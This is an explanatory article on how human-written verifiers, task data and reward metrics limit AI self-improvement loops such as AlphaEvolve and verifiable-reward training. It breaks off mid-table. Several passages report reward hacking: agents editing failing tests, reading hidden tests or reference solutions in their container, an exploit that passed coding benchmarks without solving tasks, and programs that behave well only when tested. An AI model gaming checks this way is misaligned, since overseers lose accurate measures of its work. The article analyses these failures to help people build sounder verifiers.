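# Human-specified verifiers, data and reward metrics as limits on AI self-improvement

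## How a self-improvement loop works and what people put into it

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence is a process in which an AI system helps produce a better version of itself or of its own work. In 1965, decades before any system could attempt this, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would bring about an "intelligence explosion". The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber later worked out the theory of a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. In practice, engineers run a narrower process. A language model proposes an answer, a program or a change to itself, and software scores the proposal. Proposals that score well go into the next round or become training data for the next version of the model. The score is the only measure of improvement in this process. People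 still write much of the scoring code, choose the tasks and decide which metric to improve, so how far the process can go depends partly on how well they do this.

### The loop and its four forms

Self-improvement loops differ a good deal in their machinery, but they share four steps:

1. A model proposes one or more candidates.
2. A verifier scores them. The verifier is whatever decides whether a proposal is acceptable: an answer checker, a test suite, a proof checker, or another model acting as a judge.
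3. The loop keeps the best candidates, or trains the model to produce more like them.
4. The process starts again from the improved position.

The number that the loop works to increase is its reward metric, which the verifier computes in whole or in part.

Common self-improvement loops differ in what changes from one round to the next. When a loop trains on rewards, the model's weights change. In STaR, an early method of this kind, a model writes worked solutions, trains on those that end in the correct answer, and repeats the process. In evolutionary program search, the weights stay fixed and a population of programs changes. A language model modifies the programs, replacing the random mutation used in older evolutionary algorithms.

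In a third form, agents edit their own code. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, and engineers call everything around the model (instructions, tools, memory, control code) its harness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of its own modified versions and tests them on coding benchmarks, without the proof that Schmidhuber required. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 essay on coding agents, describes a more modest case. An agent spent 17 hours and about $50 of compute revising the harness around the model Kimi K3, and the number of benchmark tasks solved rose from 69 to 79 out of 89.

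Automated research, in which the system runs experiments on how to build AI, is the most ambitious form. The simplest version is Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch. An agent proposes a change to some training code, trains a small model for a few minutes and keeps the change only if the model's error on held-out text falls. About 700 experiments yielded about 20 changes that carried over to the full training run, where they cut the time needed to match the quality of GPT-2, a model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Chen and colleagues report a much larger system, A-Evolve-Training, that managed the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. People had still set its objective and the range of changes it could try. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated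 AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda.

People disagree about whether any of this should be called "recursive." *Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves the term for changes that also improve the system's ability to make later changes, judged against a rising standard that the system cannot cheat. Hyperagents, a system that can rewrite both an agent and the code that creates new agents, comes close, but its agents cannot edit its fitness function.

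### AlphaEvolve, from evaluation function to result

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an evolutionary program search built on two of the company's language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes in some detail what people gave the system and how the system used it.

A user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluation function, which takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers to maximize. For mathematical problems, this function is often very short. If the aim is to find the largest graph with a certain property, the function runs the candidate program, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size. The starting program must run, but it can be as crude as a set of functions that return constants. Special comments mark the blocks of code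 that the system may rewrite, and the rest stays as the user wrote it.

The system then starts each round by drawing earlier programs from a database: one parent to modify and several others as inspiration. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, and a Gemini model replies with an edit, given as a passage to find and a passage to replace it with. The system applies the edit, runs the evaluation function on the new program and stores the program with its scores. Users can arrange the tests in stages of rising difficulty so that the system rejects poor programs before running the harder tests. The database is designed to preserve variety, which stops the search from concentrating on a single idea. Building on earlier programs matters, since results were markedly worse when Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time.

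The best-known result is about multiplying 4×4 matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. Every such method corresponds to a way of breaking a fixed three-dimensional array of numbers into simple pieces, and the number of pieces (the rank) equals the number of multiplications. AlphaEvolve started from a standard numerical optimizer and evolved a program to search for these pieces, rather than searching for them directly.

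The evaluation function scored each version of that program by running it from several random starting points and recording the lowest rank it reached, along with the fraction of starts that reached it. The fraction allowed the search to detect progress even when the lowest rank stayed the same. The function also rounded every entry of a solution to the nearest integer or half-integer. Numerical optimizers produce approximate solutions, and without rounding, the score could have credited some that do not work as exact algorithms. After 15 successive mutations to the program, the search produced an algorithm for multiplying complex-valued matrices with 48 multiplications.

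The record depends on which methods people decided to count when they defined the score. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, according to a footnote by Novikov and colleagues, but they do not correspond to decompositions of the array, and nobody can apply them recursively to larger matrices.

The other result fed back into AI development itself. Training Gemini relies on a kernel, a small program tuned to one operation on a chip, that multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the hardware, and engineers had been choosing it with hand-written rules. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that would reduce the kernel's running time on Google's own AI chips. The team collected realistic matrix shapes from users of the kernel, searched on half of them and tested the best rule on the other half. The new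 rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which is useful at that scale but far from an intelligence explosion. AlphaEvolve also shortened the tuning work to days, from months of engineering according to the paper, or from weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

It is easy to misjudge how much human labour such results require. Google DeepMind reports that it set up most of its 50-odd mathematical experiments within hours. However, the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao had suggested most of the open problems on which it made progress and advised on how to formulate them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts working for many months to discover the constraints and rewards that steered the system toward valid solutions. The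 two accounts are probably compatible. Writing a working evaluation function can take an afternoon, but learning what it should check takes much longer because many of the missing conditions become apparent only when early results violate them. Later users have to do this work too. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns code for computing with encrypted data, a human programmer still provides the instructions, seed code and evaluator.

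### Training on verifiable rewards

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which leaves its language models unchanged, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the model. Much of the recent progress in mathematical and coding ability has come from RLVR. The older practice was to train a second network, a reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer, and to use its predictions as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, replaced that network with a fixed function that gives a response a set reward if its answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise.

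*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how simple such a function can be. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box, where a rule could compare it with the reference answer. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the code. Responses laid out as instructed earned a separate format reward, which was added to the accuracy reward with equal weight. The developers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

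A reward by itself does not tell the training algorithm how to change the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, supplies that step by comparing responses with one another. The policy, as the model under training is called, answers the same question several times. Each response $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

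where $\mu$ is the average reward of the group and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group differ. Training makes every token (word fragment) of a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two further terms keep each update small and hold the policy near a reference version of itself.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the four responses are 408, 398, 418 and 428. Only 408 is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If the checker had mistakenly accepted 398 as well, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the advantages 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training would then reinforce the wrong answer as strongly as the right one. GRPO has no way to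 detect this error, because the verifier's marks are its only information about correctness.

If all four responses are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards the size of the update from one question scales exactly with $\sigma$, which is largest when the group splits evenly. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ produces a unanimous group of $G$ responses with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a 5% success rate, about 81% of groups of four are unanimous and produce no update. Using recorded success rates for about 215,000 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. The choice of problems therefore affects how much the model learns, even when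 the checker is perfect.

Dividing by $\sigma$ is also a design choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all responses get the same reward. In the example above, the only correct response gets an advantage of 1.73, whereas each correct response would get 1 if half the responses were correct. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which shifts weight back toward questions of medium difficulty. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which all responses get the same reward and samples more.

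### The three human inputs

Verification code determines which proposals count as valid. Data and tasks determine which cases the loop encounters, and therefore what it can learn from. The reward metric determines what makes one valid proposal better than another. These are separate decisions, even though people often write all three into one file, as the design of AlphaEvolve's evaluation function encourages.

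| Input | Matrix search (AlphaEvolve) | Gemini kernel (AlphaEvolve) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification code | Round entries, so that a recipe is exact | Let the search edit only the tiling rule, so that the arithmetic stays correct | Match the boxed answer; run programs on test cases |
| Data and tasks | Chosen matrix sizes and random starts | Matrix shapes from users, half of them held back | Problems in mathematics, coding and logic |
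| Reward metric | Lowest rank, and the share of starts that reach it | Running time on the chip | Accuracy plus format, equally weighted |

An error in one of them can do damage even when the others are sound. The kernel's arithmetic was safe and its running time was physically measured, but a rule tuned on this year's matrix shapes may work poorly for next year's models. Testing on the held-back half would not reveal this problem, because that half came from the same users.

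Verifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts. For example, a test suite that never tries an empty list can pass a sorting function that crashes on one. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects, as when a checker with "1/2" in its answer key marks "0.5" wrong. Both are common enough that researchers have measured their rates. Novikov and colleagues guarded against false positives when AlphaEvolve sped up another kernel, for the attention operation at the core of most language models. During the search, the system compared each new version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct on all possible inputs.

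Other errors lie in the metric. The intended reward is the score a proposal would get if the metric measured exactly what its designers wanted. Usually no one can compute it, so people use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Kernel running time, for example, is a proxy for the cost of training Gemini. Misspecification occurs when the metric is computed correctly but does not measure what its designers wanted. A scheduler scored on jobs finished per hour will let long, urgent jobs wait, even if the count is accurate. Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting a flaw in the verifier or the metric instead of doing the intended task, as when a coding agent edits a failing test so that its broken program passes. False positives and misspecification can go unnoticed in human-written verifiers and metrics, and reward hacking begins when a system optimizing its score finds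 them.

### Which signals deserve trust

Every self-improvement loop needs a score, so much depends on where the score comes from. Chen and colleagues rank the sources in four levels. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, rank highest because they cannot accept an invalid proof. Execution comes next: running code against tests or benchmarks is reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Third are learned judges, which include reward models and LLM judges (language models that grade responses, with or without written criteria). A learned judge's scores are only as good as its competence, and the system it grades can learn to produce whatever it rates highly. The lowest level is signals from the model itself, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers, which take almost no extra work to obtain and are the easiest to game. The lower levels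 cover more questions, since a model can report confidence about anything but few questions come with a formal proof. The ranking also assumes that the target has already been chosen, since a proof checker is just as sound on a theorem that nobody needs.

Across their 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues find that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this order. AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch belong to the top two levels. Methods in which a model criticizes its own drafts have mostly survived by adding an outside check. Chen and colleagues call the pattern qualitative and "not a measured law". Their caution is justified, because a single annotator classified the papers, 74% of which date from 2026, and frontier laboratories publish only part of their work. The stronger results in mathematics and code may also partly reflect greater research effort, since verifiers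 that are easy to run make experiments in those fields quick to do and easy to publish.

Experiments give this pattern some support but also show exceptions. In the Mirror Loop study, which Chen and colleagues cite as the most direct test, models from three providers criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, and a single verification step in the third round raised it again. The study measured how much the text changed, which is not quite the same as how much it improved. However, a high-ranking signal does not guarantee progress. In one series of training runs on code with a verifiable reward, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose and then collapsed, in some cases almost to zero. Progress also does not always require a verifier. Simple self-distillation, which trains a model on its own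 unchecked samples, has improved code generation, though where such gains run out is still an open question.

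## What a loop can reach with a fixed verifier

### The ceiling on selection

A verifier that rarely makes mistakes can still approve mostly wrong answers if few of the answers it checks are right. Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's proposals is correct. The verifier accepts correct proposals at its true-positive rate (TPR) and wrong ones at its false-positive rate (FPR). The share of accepted proposals that are correct, known as precision, is then

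$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct proposals and 5% of wrong ones. If one proposal in ten is correct, precision (the share of accepted proposals that are correct) is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or 67%. If one in a hundred is correct, precision with the same verifier falls to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15%, because there are now 99 wrong proposals for each correct one instead of 9.

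Drawing more samples does not change the precision, because a larger batch contains more correct proposals and more wrong ones that pass, in the same proportion. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a proposal is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 18 here, so odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99. Reaching 90% precision would take a ratio of 891, which at the same TPR means cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

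On small budgets the ceiling is easy to miss. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the chance of success for a system that draws $N$ samples and submits one at random from those its verifier accepts:

$$S_N = \text{precision} \times \left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the verifier accepts any given sample, so the second factor is the chance that it accepts anything at all. For the verifier above and $p$ = 0.01, the formula gives these figures:

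| Samples drawn | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the submitted one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 15.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 15.4% |

With ten samples, the verifier's errors have little effect. With a thousand, the batch almost certainly contains a correct answer, but the system still submits a wrong one about 85% of the time.

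In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered competition problems from the MATH benchmark up to 10,000 times each. As the number of samples per problem grew from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When a majority vote or a reward model had to pick the answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

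Using a single value of $p$ also makes the verifier look better than it is, because problems differ in difficulty. According to Iyengar, the same model solves an average MATH problem on 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The model's actual solve rates give 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If the verifier's error rates are the same on every problem, its precision is high on problems the model usually solves and low on those it rarely solves, where a self-improvement loop could improve the model most.

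Programming tasks with unit tests have the same ceiling. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programs, as the verifier, and much larger test suites as the ground truth. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger suites more often. Even with unlimited attempts, many of these models would do worse than GPT-4o does with one. With a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero if the penalty outweighed the benefit of a correct program. Proof checkers avoid this problem because they have no false positives. Their false negatives matter less, since the model can usually try again.

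A better model raises $p$, which helps, but its mistakes are also harder to catch. On three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that the wrong programs of stronger models pass a fixed check more often. This is consistent with the finding about weaker models, because Stroebl and colleagues measured how many accepted programs are wrong, whereas Iyengar measured how many wrong programs are accepted. Suppose a model improves from $p$ = 0.1 to $p$ = 0.5 while the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 20%. Precision still improves, from 67% to 82%. If the false-positive rate rose to 45% instead, precision would stay at 67%. A verifier's error rates therefore need to be measured again as the model improves, even if the verifier's code hasn't changed.

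### Stricter thresholds and more judges

An obvious remedy is to make the verifier stricter. If it returns a score, such as an LLM judge's mark out of ten, a higher pass mark lets through fewer wrong answers and also fewer correct ones. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible pass mark gives the verifier's ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic). Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for a given question this curve and the model's initial accuracy determine how well selection works. As the pass mark rises and the system draws more samples, accuracy approaches

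$$\frac{p \cdot T'(0)}{p \cdot T'(0) + (1-p)}$$

where $T'(0)$ is the slope of the curve at its strictest end, where the false-positive rate is close to zero. The slope does the same work here as the ratio TPR/FPR did above: a slope of 18 again gives 67% and 15%. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%. So what counts in the long run is how often wrong answers get top marks.

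The result covers two common procedures. Rejection sampling draws answers until one passes, and best-of-N draws a fixed number and keeps the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling makes better use of a given number of samples if the ROC curve is concave, as it usually is, but both approach the same limit. Dorner and colleagues also proved that reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail reward converges to rejection sampling as the penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks to zero, so the ceiling may carry over to training. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that a sampling method's exact shortfall from the best policy depends on the generator's coverage as well as on the ROC curve.

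Early results are a poor guide to the best performance a loop can reach. Performance on a small budget depends on the lenient end of the ROC curve, performance on a large one depends on the strict end, and you can infer little about one end from the other. Dorner and colleagues showed that, even for well-behaved curves, accuracy that is still rising could stop improving or eventually reach 100%. In their experiments, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered school mathematics questions and two larger models graded the answers. The two graders gave the same accuracy on small budgets but clearly different accuracy on larger ones.

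Forecasts are possible when some answers are labelled. Iyengar built a planner that uses a small set of labelled answers to estimate the verifier's error rates, then chooses how to divide a budget between samples and checks. On unseen tasks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division. The planner needs someone to supply the labels, but it only has to rank the options correctly, which is easier than predicting how accurate each will be.

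The other remedy is to use more judges. If a second verifier with the same error rates made its mistakes independently, requiring both to accept would multiply the odds by 18 twice, and precision at $p$ = 0.01 would rise from 15% to 77%. Running the same test suite twice would change nothing. Real judges fall somewhere in between, but they share many errors. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight LLM judges. A majority vote lowers precision whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This happened with real judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

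### When a model can choose among its own answers

In a self-improvement loop, the model often judges its own answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures what this can achieve using the generation-verification gap, which is the average quality of a model's answers after a verifier has filtered them minus their average quality before. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model answers a question about a babysitter's pay five times and gets three answers right (60%). The verifier accepts two of the correct answers and one wrong one, so two thirds of the remaining answers are correct and the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

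For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the precision formula gives the gap on a question directly:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{s}$$

To improve itself under the formula, a model must accept its own correct answers more often than its own wrong ones, and its answers must vary, since the gap is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. This is slightly different from the condition people often give, that a model can improve itself only where it judges better than it generates. A model could be a poor judge by any ordinary standard and still gain something.

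Many models do not meet even this condition. Song and colleagues had models from several families produce 128 answers to each question and grade their own answers. On mathematics questions, the smallest models gained nothing from filtering their answers under nearly every grading method, although they got some of the questions right. On trivia, filtering improved accuracy by less than one percentage point for models of every size, even though the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that has never learned a fact probably cannot recognize it in its own answers.

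On 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained. Selection raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from about 9% to about 26%. Smaller models did not improve because they could not check the grids reliably, even though checking a completed grid takes much less work than filling one in.

When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of generating, filtering and retraining, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The chance that a single answer is correct rose, but the chance that at least one of many answers is correct (pass@k for large k) fell, which suggests that the filter was discarding rare correct answers along with the wrong ones. Some of the first-round gain also came from learning to lay out answers in the required format. Models gave their own answers ten out of ten more often than any other score, and such generous scoring is likely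 to limit how much the loop can improve them.

Swapping the judge shows that the limit comes more from the verifier than from the procedure. When the smallest Qwen-2 model wrote the answers and the largest graded them, the gap was 25 percentage points under one grading method. With the roles reversed it was −4 points, so filtering made the answers worse. Under some grading methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with training compute. Since all these models date from 2024 or earlier, today's models can probably filter their own work on more kinds of task. But the stronger model's mistakes were again harder to detect, and a model that grades itself becomes a stronger generator whenever it becomes a stronger judge.

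### Better search and wider reach

So far the question has been how often a loop picks a correct answer. It is a separate question whether the loop could ever get a correct answer accepted. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, distinguishes three kinds of progress that can all raise a benchmark score:

- The system finds acceptable solutions more often or more cheaply.
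- Something that the rules already allowed as an option becomes the default.
- The verifier and its rules admit a solution to a task that had none before.

Only the last expands what Lu calls the closure frontier, the set of tasks that have an acceptable solution under any settings the rules permit.

The accompanying experiment is small enough to count every possible program. Each program combines 4 or 8 true-or-false inputs in a fixed tree of AND, OR and XOR operations. Every operation starts as AND. A repair agent has to change the operations until the program's output matches a target for every possible input, and a permission list fixes which operations it may change. With 8 inputs, the tree has seven operations. An agent that may edit all seven can produce 3⁷, or 2,187, different programs, while one that may edit only the bottom four can produce 81.

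Lu compared two ways of searching. The first proposes programs in a fixed order until the verifier accepts one. The second uses the same order, but when the verifier rejects a program, it also returns an input on which that program fails. The search then skips every later candidate that fails on that input. Lu ran both on every reachable target under 16 orderings, for a total of 36,864 paired runs across the four combinations of size and permissions. In the largest setting, these failing inputs cut the average number of verifier calls from 1,094 to 10.42, but both methods could reach the same 2,187 targets.

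Changing the permissions had the opposite effect. One target is true when the first half of the inputs are all true or the second half are all true. A program for it needs an OR at the top of the tree, but the narrower permissions fix that operation as AND. Lu proved that no program under these permissions computes the target, at any size of tree. Better search can't overcome that limit, but changing one line of the permission list can. AlphaEvolve's users make a similar decision when they mark which blocks of code the system may rewrite. If they let it change only a kernel's tiling rule, it can't discover a different way to multiply matrices.

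Better search is not a lesser achievement. With 16 inputs, the same tree would have 15 operations and about 14 million possible programs, so searching in a fixed order would take about seven million verifier calls on average. For problems of realistic size, a solution that would take a billion years to find is out of reach in practice, even if the rules allow it. The count of verifier calls leaves out the work of filtering candidates, and the experiment involved no language model. Lu's distinction is most useful as a rule about evidence. Showing that a system can now do something its verifier could never have accepted before takes an argument about what the old rules allowed, and a higher score is not enough.

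### Why no automatic verifier can be perfect

The limits above depend on how good the verifier is. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no verifier can be perfect if it has to work for every possible program. The verifier in the paper compares the current agent with a proposed replacement and must always stop with a yes or a no. It is *sound* if it approves only real improvements and *complete* if it approves all of them. A perfect verifier would be both. Either property is easy to get alone, since rejecting everything is sound and approving everything is complete.

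The proof that no verifier is both sound and complete constructs a candidate that the verifier must misclassify. Let an agent score 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The current agent outputs 0. The candidate runs the verifier on itself, then outputs 0 if the verifier approves it and 1 if the verifier rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard theorem of computability, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the verifier approves the candidate, the candidate is no improvement, so the verifier is unsound. If the verifier rejects it, the candidate is an improvement, so the verifier is incomplete.

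Moser and colleagues showed that no search procedure can always return an improvement when the list of proposals contains one, even if it doesn't have to judge every candidate and can read the code that generates the proposals. They constructed a generator whose first proposal outputs 1 only if the search does not choose it, and whose other proposals all copy the current agent. The first proposal becomes worthless if the search chooses it, but is an improvement the search has missed if it chooses anything else or nothing.

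Letting the verifier make random choices does not help if it must still be right at least two thirds of the time in every case. Hiding the verifier's code makes the candidate it fails on harder to find, but that candidate still exists. Requiring a proof with each proposal, as the Gödel machine does, keeps the verifier sound, but the verifier will then miss infinitely many real improvements.

The guarantee returns if the verifier runs each candidate for at most $T$ steps, considers at most $B$ proposals, and checks only whether a candidate succeeds within $T$ steps. It can then test every proposal and report an improvement whenever there is one. The trick in the proof no longer works, because the candidate would have to run the whole search itself, which takes more than $T$ steps.

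However, the guarantee now concerns the time-limited score, and Moser and colleagues showed that this score can rise in every round while the true score falls. Imagine an agent that solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another:

| Round | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
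| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update is an improvement by the verifier's only measure. The agent does not need to know anything about the verifier, and none of its programs refers to itself. Rerunning the tests with a longer time limit would expose the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend doing that occasionally.

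### Statistical classifiers and sound verifiers

Another line of argument concerns how many mistakes a verifier makes over a long run. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters, some safe and some unsafe. Over an unending run, the expected number of unsafe changes the verifier accepts should be finite, and the expected number of safe changes it accepts should be infinite.

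Scrivens's main result concerns statistical classifiers, which judge a change by features that safe and unsafe changes share to some degree. Such a classifier's true-positive rate is at most a constant times a power of its false-positive rate, so making it strict enough to keep the total risk finite also lowers the rate at which it accepts safe changes. If the permitted false-positive rate shrinks as a power of the step number, the two demands are incompatible. For some slower schedules the proof does not apply, and a classifier could in principle meet both.

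Suppose that in a finite run of a million steps, the classifier may accept one unsafe change on average, and that its scores for safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. That allows a false-positive rate of one in a million per step, at which even the best classifier accepts about 87 safe changes in total. A sound verifier that recognizes half of the safe changes accepts 500,000. The classifier's limit differs from the ceiling in *ROC-n-reroll* because, with bell curves of this kind, precision approaches 100% as the threshold rises, but very few changes are accepted.

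Scrivens's example of a sound verifier accepts only versions of a model whose parameters lie within a certain distance of a starting point. If the starting parameters are known to be safe by some margin, and there is a bound on how much behaviour can change as the parameters move, then every version within a certain radius is sure to be safe. Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, counting a version as safe if its error on held-out text, measured as perplexity, stayed below twice the starting value. All 50 versions tested inside the radius were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it. Approving all 150 would therefore have produced only eight errors. Scrivens estimated the bound from sampled perturbations and added a safety factor, so the guarantee depends on the estimate being right.

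The two kinds of verifier also differ less sharply than the theorem suggests, because checking a distance is itself a yes-or-no rule. The limit on classifiers does not apply to it because no unsafe version lies inside the radius, so the assumption that safe and unsafe changes overlap does not hold there. The advantage comes from knowing something about how the system responds to change, and a classifier that used the same distance as a feature would share it.

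A verifier that stays within a fixed distance of its starting point can approve half a million safe changes without the system necessarily improving. Someone has to certify a new starting point before it can go further. Scrivens lists settings where the limits do not apply, including short runs, discrete sets of possible changes and systems that restrict their changes to a safe region beforehand.

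### What worst-case theorems mean for ordinary loops

Moser and colleagues state that their impossibility theorems do not rule out self-improvement or show that any particular system is broken. The theorems rule out a verifier that is right about every program from every possible generator, which no one running a loop needs. Their result for single candidates is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can decide every interesting question about what other programs do. Programmers work under that restriction and can still test software and prove some of it correct.

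Ordinary loops also violate the proof's assumptions. AlphaEvolve's search for matrix algorithms checked finite objects with exact arithmetic, and a real run ends after a finite number of proposals. A candidate in such a search cannot contain the whole search. A much simpler program could still fool a verifier by detecting when it is being tested and behaving well only then. Whether models write such programs, and how often, has to be found by experiment, because computability theory is little help in predicting it.

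Moser and colleagues exempt verifiers that consult a human, reasoning that a person is not a computable procedure that always halts. This choice about how to model people does not show that they do any better. A reviewer with an afternoon to approve a change cannot determine how it will behave forever. A person can, however, add information from outside the loop, such as that a slow correct answer is worth more than a fast wrong one.

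The falling true score deserves more attention from people who run loops, because a time limit alone can cause it. But the result shows only that such a decline is possible. Moser and colleagues chose every update in their chain to trade a slow success for a fast success and a failure, and the updates in a real loop may well raise both scores. It is still an open problem how fast the two scores can diverge when proposals adapt to the testing schedule.

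The precision formula is a better guide in practice, because it concerns averages and anyone can estimate its inputs from labelled examples. The rarer the errors, the more examples this takes. In the opening example, where one proposal in a hundred is correct, 90% precision required a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. To be 95% confident that a verifier's rate is that low, a tester would have to show it about 3,000 wrong proposals and see it reject every one. The tester would also need a more reliable method than the verifier to establish that all 3,000 were wrong.

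## How verifiers go wrong

### Four places where errors enter

Most verifiers in everyday use make mistakes far more often than one time in a thousand, and many of these mistakes do not come from the code that does the checking. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that they enter at four points. Suppose again that a model has to multiply 17 by 24:

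- The reference answer (the answer key, test suite or formal statement that the verifier compares a response with) may be wrong. If the key gives 398, the verifier rejects every correct response.
- The software that extracts the final answer may miss it. If it reads only what stands in a box, it finds nothing in "the answer is 408".
- The check itself may be faulty. A checker that compares characters rejects "408.0".
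- The model may have access to the environment where the check runs, so that it can read the key or change the checker.

Errors at the first two points can be large. Gupta and Joshi report annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks that ask for a database query. They also cite the Tulu 3 team's finding that changing only the extraction method can change a model's score on MATH by up to 10 percentage points.

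Access problems are common in environments for coding agents, because the agent often works in the same container (an isolated copy of a computer system) as its tests. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists several found during a single reinforcement learning run. One public environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, another left the real fix in the project's version history, and a third kept reference solutions on a branch that the agent could open. Although the developers had audited their environments before training, they made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Veritas* that one exploit scored 100% on three prominent coding benchmarks without solving any task. The official verifiers ran their tests in a container that the agent could modify, and relied on the output.

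### Answer checkers

When programs that compare a final answer with an answer key make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often three widely used open-source checkers do this. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of four sets of mathematics problems, collected answers from several models and had GPT-4o label whether each answer matched the key. Two human annotators labelled 1,000 examples and nearly always agreed with GPT-4o.

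When a checker accepted an answer from the strongest of these models, the answer matched the key at least 98% of the time. Recall, the share of correct answers that a checker accepts (the TPR in the precision formula), was lower. The last column comes from a separate test on questions from broader fields, including physics and finance:

| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
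|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
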